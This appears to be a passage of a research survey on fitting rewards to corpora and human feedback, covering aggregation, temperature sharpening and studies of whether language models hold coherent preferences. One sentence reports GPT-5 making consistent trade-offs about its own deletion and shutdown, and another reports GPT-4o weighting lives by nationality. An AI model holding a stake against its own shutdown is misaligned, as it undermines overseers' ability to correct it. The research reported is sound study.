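Authors who each have an ideal length for a summary can fail the test. Suppose one author loses a point for every word a summary is above or below 100 words, and another does the same for 300 words. Their average loss is 100 points at every length from 100 to 300 words, so the averaged author has no single ideal length. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that a representative always exists within a broad enough class, such as all concave utilities, but it may be quite unlike the people it represents.

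### Predicting without representing

Jerison argues that economists shouldn't abandon representative consumers. Data on total purchases over time seldom contradict a single maximizer. If people's shares of income are fixed and they buy more of every good as they get richer, the error in using a representative consumer to judge welfare can't be large for the price changes economists typically study. *Discrete Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* concludes that the representative's preferences are always a sound basis for judging total welfare in a broad class of models where varied consumers choose between products.

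Predictions can still fail when a change affects some people more than others. Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Such a rule constrains only some investors, so the representative who matches the market before the rule no longer matches it afterwards. Similarly, a ban on the document NN affects type B authors most, so the log-probability reward mispredicted what authors who know about the ban would write.

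A single maximizer may also need strange preferences or beliefs to fit the data. Kirman discusses why total US consumption varies less than a standard single-consumer model predicts from changes in income. Some economists kept the single consumer and assumed that it took into account changes in income over the very long run. Clarida instead reproduced the smooth pattern with ordinary savers who differed only in age. Fitting the two-author corpus with a single reward similarly requires an artificial reward for repetition.

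For text, the defence therefore covers only a fitted reward's predictions of what the same mix of authors will write under the same conditions. A next-token predictor already makes those predictions. The reasons for expecting small errors about welfare depend on prices and incomes, which have no counterpart in a corpus.

### One reward for many judges

Developers of chat assistants often fit one reward to many people using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and the developers pool the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual model, in which people choose between two answers by the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1. The developers find the reward that makes the recorded comparisons most probable, then train the assistant to earn a high reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in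 *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the imaginary person with this reward a "mythical" representative user.

Suppose 60 per cent of people value X at 1 and Y at 0, while 40 per cent value X at 0 and Y at 10. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, X wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But on average, people value X at 0.6 and Y at 4.

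A better way of fitting the reward can't solve this. If the minority valued Y at 1 instead of 10, people would make the same choices, but X would have the higher average utility, by 0.6 to 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else.

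Noise in people's choices can help, because it reveals how strong their preferences are. If everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, the majority picks X only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks Y. X then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so the fitted reward favours Y. But with a larger majority, the fitted reward is wrong again. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad and colleagues note that when 70 per cent of people mildly prefer one option, the fitted reward favours it however strongly the other 30 per cent prefer the alternative.

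### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people differ in ways the reward can't take into account, standard preference learning ranks three or more options by Borda count, a known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that an option with a higher average win rate always gets a higher fitted reward, assuming unlimited data and a reward that can assign any number to each option. At the best fit, the derivative of the fitting objective with respect to each option's reward is zero, which means that the model predicts that option's average win rate exactly. The result follows because the predicted win rate rises with the option's reward.

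This rule tends to favour compromises. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), three equally common types of people rate summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

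Under the Boltzmann rule, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time. They therefore get the highest fitted reward despite having the lowest average utility.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of people. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, and it ranks above the first when the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives. When the third answer makes up 4 per cent, the first ranks above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed.

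Real reward models can't assign a separate number to every possible answer, which makes a further error possible. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. For some populations, fitting such a reward ranks one answer above another even though every person prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights determine every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall can get a comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it. The mythical user then disagrees with everyone about those two answers, as Jerison's representative consumer does about its choices.

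### Limiting the error

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted ranking does match average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option, except for some unusual distributions. The example with X and Y fails this condition because people's ratings of Y vary ten times as much as their ratings of X.

Aouad and colleagues show that the usual fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences. If rewards are linear in an answer's features, and the differences between answers are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's rewards. A choice that someone makes with probability p adds p(1 − p) to that person's weight. A choice made with probability 0.5 adds 0.25, while one made with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01.

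Their remedy is to fit a reward that agrees with the majority in as many comparisons as possible, without trying to match the size of each majority. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent of comparisons. It would still choose X over Y in the example above, where the differences are far from symmetric.

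Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case, when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people follow the Boltzmann rule. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best possible average utility is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times what the method achieves. With β set to 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the bound is 2.53. For a single fitted reward, the worst-case ratio is at least about β when β is large, and it grows no faster than β². It can grow exponentially with β if training must also keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

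More information about each person can reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that in some models, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, as long as we know which comparisons came from the same person.

### Documents as votes

A corpus contains choices but no pairwise comparisons. If people write whichever of two phrases they prefer, and 60 per cent write X, the log-probability reward favours X by 0.41, as does a reward fitted to noiseless comparisons. With three or more options, the two methods can disagree. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank the greetings "Dear", "Hello" and "Hi" in that order, 35 per cent rank them in the reverse order, and 25 per cent rank "Hello" first, "Dear" second and "Hi" last. The log-probability reward then ranks "Hello" last, while a reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks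 it first.

| Greeting | Share of documents | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Dear | 40% | 52.5% |
| Hi | 35% | 35% |
| Hello | 25% | 62.5% |

The corpus reflects only people's first choices, so the log-probability reward ranks "Hello" last, while a reward fitted to comparisons by the same people ranks it first. Neither reward reflects how strongly anyone prefers one greeting to another, so any of the three greetings could have the highest average utility.

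## Sampling from the population and maximizing the fitted reward

If authors pursued the log-probability reward, an agent that collected more of it should write better text than they do. But as we saw, the agent that maximizes this reward in the two-author corpus always writes YY, the worst of the four documents by type B's reward.

Maximizing any reward narrows what an agent writes in this way. If the agent writes document x with probability q(x), its expected reward is

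Σ q(x) r(x),

which is a weighted average of the documents' rewards. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if all the weight is on documents that tie for the highest reward. Writing one of these documents every time is therefore always optimal, and if there is no tie, it is the only optimal policy. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, prove the same result for the choice of a single token. The expected reward is linear in q, so the agent gains nothing by varying what it writes. An entropy bonus changes this by rewarding variety.

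### Lowering the temperature

We can move gradually from sampling to maximizing by reducing the weight on entropy. Suppose the agent's reward is log p(x) and its entropy has weight T. Its score is then

E_q[log p(x) − T log q(x)] = T · E_q[log p(x)^(1/T) − log q(x)].

The best policy writes each document with probability proportional to p(x)^(1/T), where the weight T is called the temperature. This follows from the earlier argument for why the log-probability reward fits the corpus. At T = 1 the agent reproduces the corpus, and at T = 0.5 it squares every document's probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

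| Temperature | YY | YN | NY | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Developers who train a language model on a reward usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, which also prevents complete collapse. If the reward is log p(x) and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy is proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the same result as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Setting λ to 0.01 raises every probability to the power 101, which makes YY about 10¹⁷ times as likely as NN.

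Language models usually apply temperature to one token at a time rather than to the whole text. In the two-author corpus this makes little difference, since a temperature of 0.5 at each token gives YY a probability of 0.63 and NN 0.32. But *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that the two methods can favour different texts. Suppose 40 per cent of letters begin "Dear Madam", and the other 60 per cent begin "Hello" followed by one of three equally common names. "Hello" is the more likely first word, but "Dear Madam" is the most likely complete greeting, because each "Hello" greeting has a probability of only 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, "Dear Madam" has a probability of 0.57 if we apply temperature to whole greetings and 0.31 if we apply it to one word at a time.

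So the most likely text may not come from the largest group. If a minority all copy the same form letter, that letter can be more likely than any single text from the majority, who use their own words.

### Empty and repetitive text

Maximization can produce strange text even with only one author. Suppose a type A author writes documents of 100 letters. The most likely document is Y repeated 100 times, but the author writes it only about once in 38,000 documents. A typical document has around ten Ns, because about 17 trillion possible documents have exactly ten, although each of these is less likely than the one with none.

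If the Ns are mistakes, the author was trying to write the document with no Ns. But if the author includes them on purpose, as a novelist sometimes chooses a less predictable word, the most likely document is a poor imitation of the author's writing.

Researchers noticed this problem years before Li and colleagues proposed extracting rewards from language models. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne searched for the translation with the highest probability under a neural translation model for each sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was an empty string. In the same year, Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for high-probability continuations with the language model GPT-2 often produced text that repeated the same phrases, whereas people's writing regularly included less likely words.

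Empty text can be the most probable output because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. An empty output with a probability of one in 100,000 is ten times as likely, although almost nobody would write it.

### Judging answers with the extracted reward

The extracted reward can still be useful for comparing two complete answers to the same question. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Their reward gave the better answer the higher score 70.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose. It was 15 percentage points more accurate than that model on chat, but less accurate on mathematics, code and safety. On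 the pairs classed as hard, its accuracy was 49.4 per cent, about the same as guessing.

This result is impressive for a reward that needed no further training. But Li and colleagues extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The model's log-probabilities therefore reflect that training as well as the original corpus, so the result doesn't show how well a reward from the corpus alone would do.

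In another experiment, they put a description of a field in front of each question and extracted a separate reward for each description. The table shows how accurately two of these rewards predict people's preferences in the two fields.

| | Academic preferences | Literature and art preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with academic prompt | 76.9% | 57.5% |
| Reward with literary prompt | 32.0% | 63.0% |

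With the literary prompt, the reward favoured the wrong academic answer about two thirds of the time, so the prompt often reversed the ranking. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users could adapt the reward to their own values without retraining. The reversal also suggests that the model contains a family of rewards and that the context selects one. We can still write the family as a single function of the prefix, just as the log-probability reward for the two-author corpus favours Y after a first Y and N after a first N. But someone who wants to know what the corpus's authors value would have to choose a prompt.

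### Maximizing the reward in mathematics

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to earn a high reward from a frozen copy of itself, with a penalty of weight 0.01 for departing from the original model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME competition problems, from 19.0 to 20.4. In one example, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into nonsense, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution.

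They explain the gain with their theorem that maximizing the extracted reward stops small errors from accumulating over a long answer. But much of the gain may come simply from concentrating on likely text. Karan and Du tested the same base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, without training it further.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Lower temperature at each token | 69.0% |
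| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check of answers | 78.5% |

The method sharpens whole answers by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version based partly on the probability the model assigns to each one. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On a set of programming problems, the method scored higher than the reinforcement-learning model, which had been trained only on mathematics.

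Even in mathematics, Karan and Du got their highest accuracy by raising probabilities to the fourth power, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, rather than by always choosing the most likely answer. When they allowed many attempts at each problem, their sampler also solved more problems than the model trained by reinforcement learning, whose answers had become too similar.

### Templates in creative writing

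Wang and colleagues tried the log-probability reward on open-ended writing. A request for a story has many good answers, unlike a mathematics problem, which usually has one right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 high-quality writing samples, then used the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as a reward while training it on prompts from the other half.

The reward raised most scores, but the model's entropy fell steadily and its writing became more repetitive and formulaic. Wang and colleagues call this "triviality bias". They also asked three language models to pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts. These sentences scored slightly lower on average under the log-probability reward than ordinary ones, −1.11 against −1.08.

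Their correction adds a bonus for words that are characteristic of good writing. If s is a token's probability under the fine-tuned model and b is its probability before fine-tuning, the corrected reward is

log s + 3(1 − s)² log(s/b).

Suppose fine-tuning raised one token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9, and another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The log-probability reward strongly favours the first token, giving it −0.11 and the second −1.20. With the correction, the first token gets −0.10 and the second gets 0.41. The factor (1 − s)² keeps the bonus small for tokens to which the model already assigns a very high probability.

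| Test | Fine-tuned model | Log-probability reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Continuing a narrative | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics (average, with a different model) | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

The corrected reward also scored the sentences the judges had picked higher on average than the others (−0.80 versus −0.93). But language models both picked the best sentences and graded the writing, so these results may partly reflect model preferences rather than those of human readers.

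The correction doesn't remove the cause of the collapse. Both models stay frozen during training, so the corrected reward is still a fixed number for each token in each context, and the expected reward is still linear in the policy. Without an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from the original model, the optimal policy would still write the same text every time, though the correction changes which text. In the experiments, entropy still fell with the correction, but more slowly.

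An alternative is to keep entropy in the objective. Wulfmeier and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned language models with a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains the model to match the distribution of the example texts. Compared with ordinary next-token prediction, this method performed equally well or better on tasks such as summarizing news and solving arithmetic problems, and it produced more varied outputs. So extracting a reward doesn't make text uniform, as long as the model isn't then trained only to maximize that reward.

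### Wording and meaning

A reward based on log-probabilities also tends to score answers differently when they have the same meaning but different wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning a reward from pairs of better and worse answers. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has raised its log-probability. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Both can be trained from the same language model on the same data.

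In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

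Their analysis of training explains how this can happen. Raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of other words that could appear in the same place, including "Sure". A word that means the same as the preferred one can therefore lose reward because it is a likely alternative. The explicit model avoids this problem if the network represents "Yes" and "Sure" similarly.

The difference was smaller with realistic data, and sometimes went the other way.

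| Test after training on general chat | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues also reject the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained implicit models to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. The models identified the correct route in 99.3 per cent of new test pairs, but produced no correct routes.

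These models learned from preferences, so the experiments don't directly test a reward extracted from a corpus. But different wordings of the same message also split the probability in a corpus, as the three versions of "Hello" did. Adding up the probabilities of texts with the same meaning would fix this, but someone would first have to decide which texts mean the same thing.

### Better than every player

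Picking the most likely option sometimes produces better behaviour than any author's. Zhang and colleagues trained language models to predict the moves in online chess games, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models were given the moves as text, without the board. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always picks the most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

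In their setting, every player contributes equally in every position, so ordinary sampling earns only the average of the players' expected rewards and can't beat the best player. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose ten players each understand a different tenth of all positions and otherwise choose at random among 20 legal moves. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other nine sometimes find it by luck, so its probability in the mixture is

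1/10 + 9/10 × 1/20 = 0.145.

Each of the other moves has a probability of 0.045. A model that always picks the most likely move therefore plays perfectly, even though each player understands only a tenth of the game.

The vote has to pick good moves in the positions that matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best player if and only if always picking the most likely move does. They used a chess engine to analyse games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, and found that lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

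The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data were less diverse, and they found that stronger players' choices varied less in common positions. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 may share misunderstandings that a vote can't correct.

Chess players also share an unusually clear aim, since nearly all of them want to win. White and Black want opposite results, but the record always shows whose turn it is, so a move that most players would choose is evidence about what works.

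### Experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to factual knowledge. They invented a world of fictional people and places, then generated texts from simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their texts was right more than 80 per cent of the time if it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

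Real people often share misconceptions, and then the most common answer can be wrong. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. Each would get 60 per cent of an equal mixture of questions right. But if the doctor wrote 80 per cent of the medical texts and the lawyer 80 per cent of the legal ones, a model that reproduces their texts would be right

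0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

of the time in both fields, even without lowering the temperature. This doesn't contradict the result for chess, because the subject now affects who is likely to be writing, just as the prefix does in the next-token rule.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, and a strong tendency to write about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. They also tested questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple statistical shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

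All these experiments measure success by a standard that applies to every author, such as winning a game or stating a true fact. They don't show that concentration improves text when the authors want different things.

### Removing errors and removing minorities

The two-author corpus shows both effects. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of mixed documents, YN and NY, from 18 to 4 per cent, but reduces NN only from 33 to 30 per cent. If type A authors always mean to write Y and type B authors always mean to write N, every mixed document contains a slip, so this temperature removes most of the slips but little of what type B authors mean to write. At 0.25 the slips have almost disappeared, and lowering the temperature further mainly replaces NN with YY.

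If both types were trying to write the correct letter and Y was correct, replacing NN would be an improvement, just as a chess model improves when it stops making a common blunder. If type B authors prefer N, replacing NN removes a minority's choice, and the same can happen to minority views on moral questions.

The outcome at very low temperatures also depends heavily on small differences in group size. If each type wrote exactly half of the documents, YY and NN would tie, and both would survive at any temperature above zero. If a few prolific authors raised type A's share to 51 per cent, YY would be the likeliest document, and a maximizing agent would never write NN.

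If we had author labels, we could remove slips and keep minority authors by sharpening each author's distribution separately and then mixing the results. In the limit, 60 per cent of documents would be YY and 40 per cent NN. A prompt can partly replace the labels. If someone supplies N as the first letter, a maximizing agent continues with N, because the prefix suggests a type B author. Type B disappears only when the prompt gives no sign of a type B author.

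Word frequencies alone don't show whether a less common choice is an error. Suppose 60 per cent of authors write "color" and 40 per cent write "colour", while 60 per cent write "receive" and 40 per cent write "recieve". Always choosing the more common spelling eliminates British spelling in the first case and corrects a mistake in the second. Records of how people revise their drafts could help tell the cases apart.

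## Learned norms as a population average or as an objective

When people disagree about a moral norm, no dictionary can show which side has made the mistake. A model trained on their writing could also have learned several different things about the norm. In the case of promise-keeping, it could have learned:

- how often people endorse the norm
- what a given kind of author would say about it
- which option would win a majority vote
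- a reward that ranks the possible outcomes

These can all give different advice. Suppose 60 per cent of people endorse keeping promises as a rule and 40 per cent reject the rule. The 60 per cent is made up of 35 per cent who allow no exceptions and 25 per cent who allow one when a relative needs help. Sam has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but Sam's father needs a lift to hospital that day. The table shows how highly each group values four things Sam could do, assuming their scores share a common unit.

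| | No exceptions (35%) | Some exceptions (25%) | Reject the norm (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Pay someone else to help the friend | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.45 |
| Cancel and make it up to the friend later | 1 | 10 | 7 | 5.65 |
| Cancel and owe nothing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.25 |

The endorsement rate supports keeping the promise because it contains no information about exceptions. An author who rejects the norm would tell Sam to cancel and owe nothing. Cancelling and making it up later would beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote. Paying someone else has the highest average score, although no group ranks it first.

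### What prediction averages

A model trained to predict the next token learns what text tends to follow a given prefix, so people who write more count for more. This differs from the share of people who endorse a norm, which is roughly what people usually mean when they say a model has learned "the average view". Suppose 60% of people accept a norm about promises, but those who reject it each write three posts about promises for every one that an endorser writes. Two thirds of the posts will then reject a norm that most people accept.

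Much of the text about promises doesn't state a norm. Newspapers report broken election pledges, and novels depict husbands who lie. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* notes that the term "social norm" covers what people regularly do, what they expect of others, how they punish deviance and how they think one should behave. Its ratings measure only the last, but a corpus mixes all four. People may break promises often, expect others to do the same, and still think it wrong.

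Norms also vary by place and time. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Compared with data from 20 years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A corpus with text from both periods blends their norms.

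Even if a corpus contained only sincere advice, someone would have to decide how to summarize it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean, median and mode of a distribution over texts can differ, and that the text a model writes by always taking the most likely token may differ from all of them. In Sam's case, the most common first choice is to cancel and owe nothing, but the median choice, with the options ordered as in the table, is to cancel and make it up later. Several of these statistics were correlated in the paper's experiment, so the choice between them sometimes matters less.

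A model's answers can also mix what is common with what is good. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for 36 quantities, such as hours of television a day. In 24 cases, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 often gave a number near three whatever the question, including 3.7 for calories in a day. In a more convincing experiment, they invented a hobby called "glubbing", gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, and described more glubbing as either healthy or unhealthy. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its first number shifted in the healthier direction.

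### Whose opinions models reproduce

Developers usually take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their further-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economic issues in the United States. When the models answered as individual participants, the spread of answers was closer to the real survey's for the base model in every pair. The base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the further-trained versions roughly doubled them.

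The trained models were usually better at estimating the percentages directly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, misplacing about 14 per cent of the probability, compared with 27 per cent for a guess that gives every answer equal probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar contrast. When they repeatedly gave a trained model the same persona and question, it returned the same answer every time on more than half of the questions. A trained model may therefore estimate accurately how often people endorse a norm without endorsing it that often in its own answers.

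Models also reflect some countries more than others. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covers 20 countries and finds that models' values are by far the closest to those of the United States. Telling a model which country to represent may not correct this. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, prompted five models to answer as people from 15 countries. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, almost twice as much as different countries' answers differed from one another.

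### From the corpus to the model

Since a single reward tells us so little about a corpus's authors, it is tempting to conclude that norms learned from a corpus can't be an objective. That argument needs four premises:

1. No informative single reward explains the corpus.
2. A model trained on the corpus reproduces its mixture of behaviour and forms no coherent preferences of its own.
3. A system that reproduces such a mixture doesn't pursue any of its norms as an objective.
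4. Later training doesn't give the model an objective.

The first premise goes further than the evidence. Fitting a reward doesn't show that authors share an aim, but nobody has ruled out a short, predictive reward. Authors may also share a core of norms, such as those against cruelty and cheating, even if they disagree about politics. A reward for that core could be informative about part of the corpus. Earlier research reviewed by Eriksson and colleagues found that people within a society generally agree about which behaviour is appropriate in which situation, although societies differ.

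However, people can share a norm and disagree about how much it matters. All three groups in Sam's case could agree that breaking a promise is bad, other things being equal, and still rank the four options differently. A reward would have to specify how bad breaking a promise is compared with leaving a parent without a lift.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that seven base models represent five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in separate directions of their internal states, though the statistical threshold for calling them separate was low. The result suggests that models learn to distinguish moral concerns from prediction alone, but it doesn't show that they learn how to weigh one against another.

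### Evidence for coherent preferences

The second premise would be false if a model trained on many authors' text developed coherent preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each model's choices, giving each outcome a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

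Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

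A lack of cycles doesn't show that the choices come from a single set of aims. Majority votes on Sam's four options produce no cycles either, although the three groups want different things. The votes put cancelling and making it up later at the top, followed by paying someone else, cancelling and owing nothing, and finally keeping the promise.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o discounts future money roughly hyperbolically, as people tend to. But a group can show the same pattern even when each member, like Constantine and Patience, discounts at a constant rate. GPT-4o could have learned the pattern from individuals or from the population.

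*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven smaller models, including on dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The paper also tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model has one ranking and its judgements of every item are equally noisy, then for any three items, its choice between the first and third should be at least as one-sided as its choices between neighbouring items. Almost every model violated this condition on almost every task. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can also violate it, because they allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. However, they can't explain a consistent cycle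 like the one in GPT-OSS 20B.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. It also took three rankings to describe people's answers to the car dilemmas. The first, behind 59 per cent of their choices, favoured protecting children and pregnant women. The second, behind 26 per cent, favoured protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors, and the third accounted for the remaining 15 per cent. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, and it resembled the most common human one. In this case at least, a model trained on text by many people makes choices that look like those of one kind of person.

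Multiple rankings don't always reflect multiple values. Chawla and colleagues also found multiple rankings in answers to factual questions. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver came third in two of the resulting rankings and 41st in another, which reflects errors about Denver's population.

### Changing the question

If a model had a stable reward over outcomes, rewording a question shouldn't change its preferences much. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in a survey, or asked models for an option's text instead of its number. This often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

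They also repeated an experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when forced to express a preference, but it chose a neutral option in every comparison when one was added. A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option would hide, but a tenfold difference in value is hard to reconcile with choosing the neutral option every time. Alternatively, later training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whatever its other choices imply.

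Other results are mixed. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu and Wang, 2025) compared four models' stated principles with their choices in specific situations, and found that a minor change in prompt format could often reverse a choice. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), GPT-4o made consistent trade-offs in all six categories tested, but the newer GPT-5 did so in only three, including deletion and shutdown. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models have a stable core of values, but that the values they express also depend on the prompt and on their reasoning before they answer.

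A stable ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven instruction-trained models, and the utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the model's favoured outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, about chance. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

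The models could therefore improve their work, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to. They may have treated the sponsor as fictional, so the experiment doesn't rule out that their preferences would matter in other settings. It does show that a utility fitted to a model's choices between outcomes doesn't necessarily predict how hard the model works to bring them about.

Most of these studies tested models that had received further training after pre-training, so they can't establish how much coherence comes from prediction alone. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities and suggested that overlapping pre-training data is a cause. Similar methods of later training could also explain the similarity.

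### Objectives within a mixture

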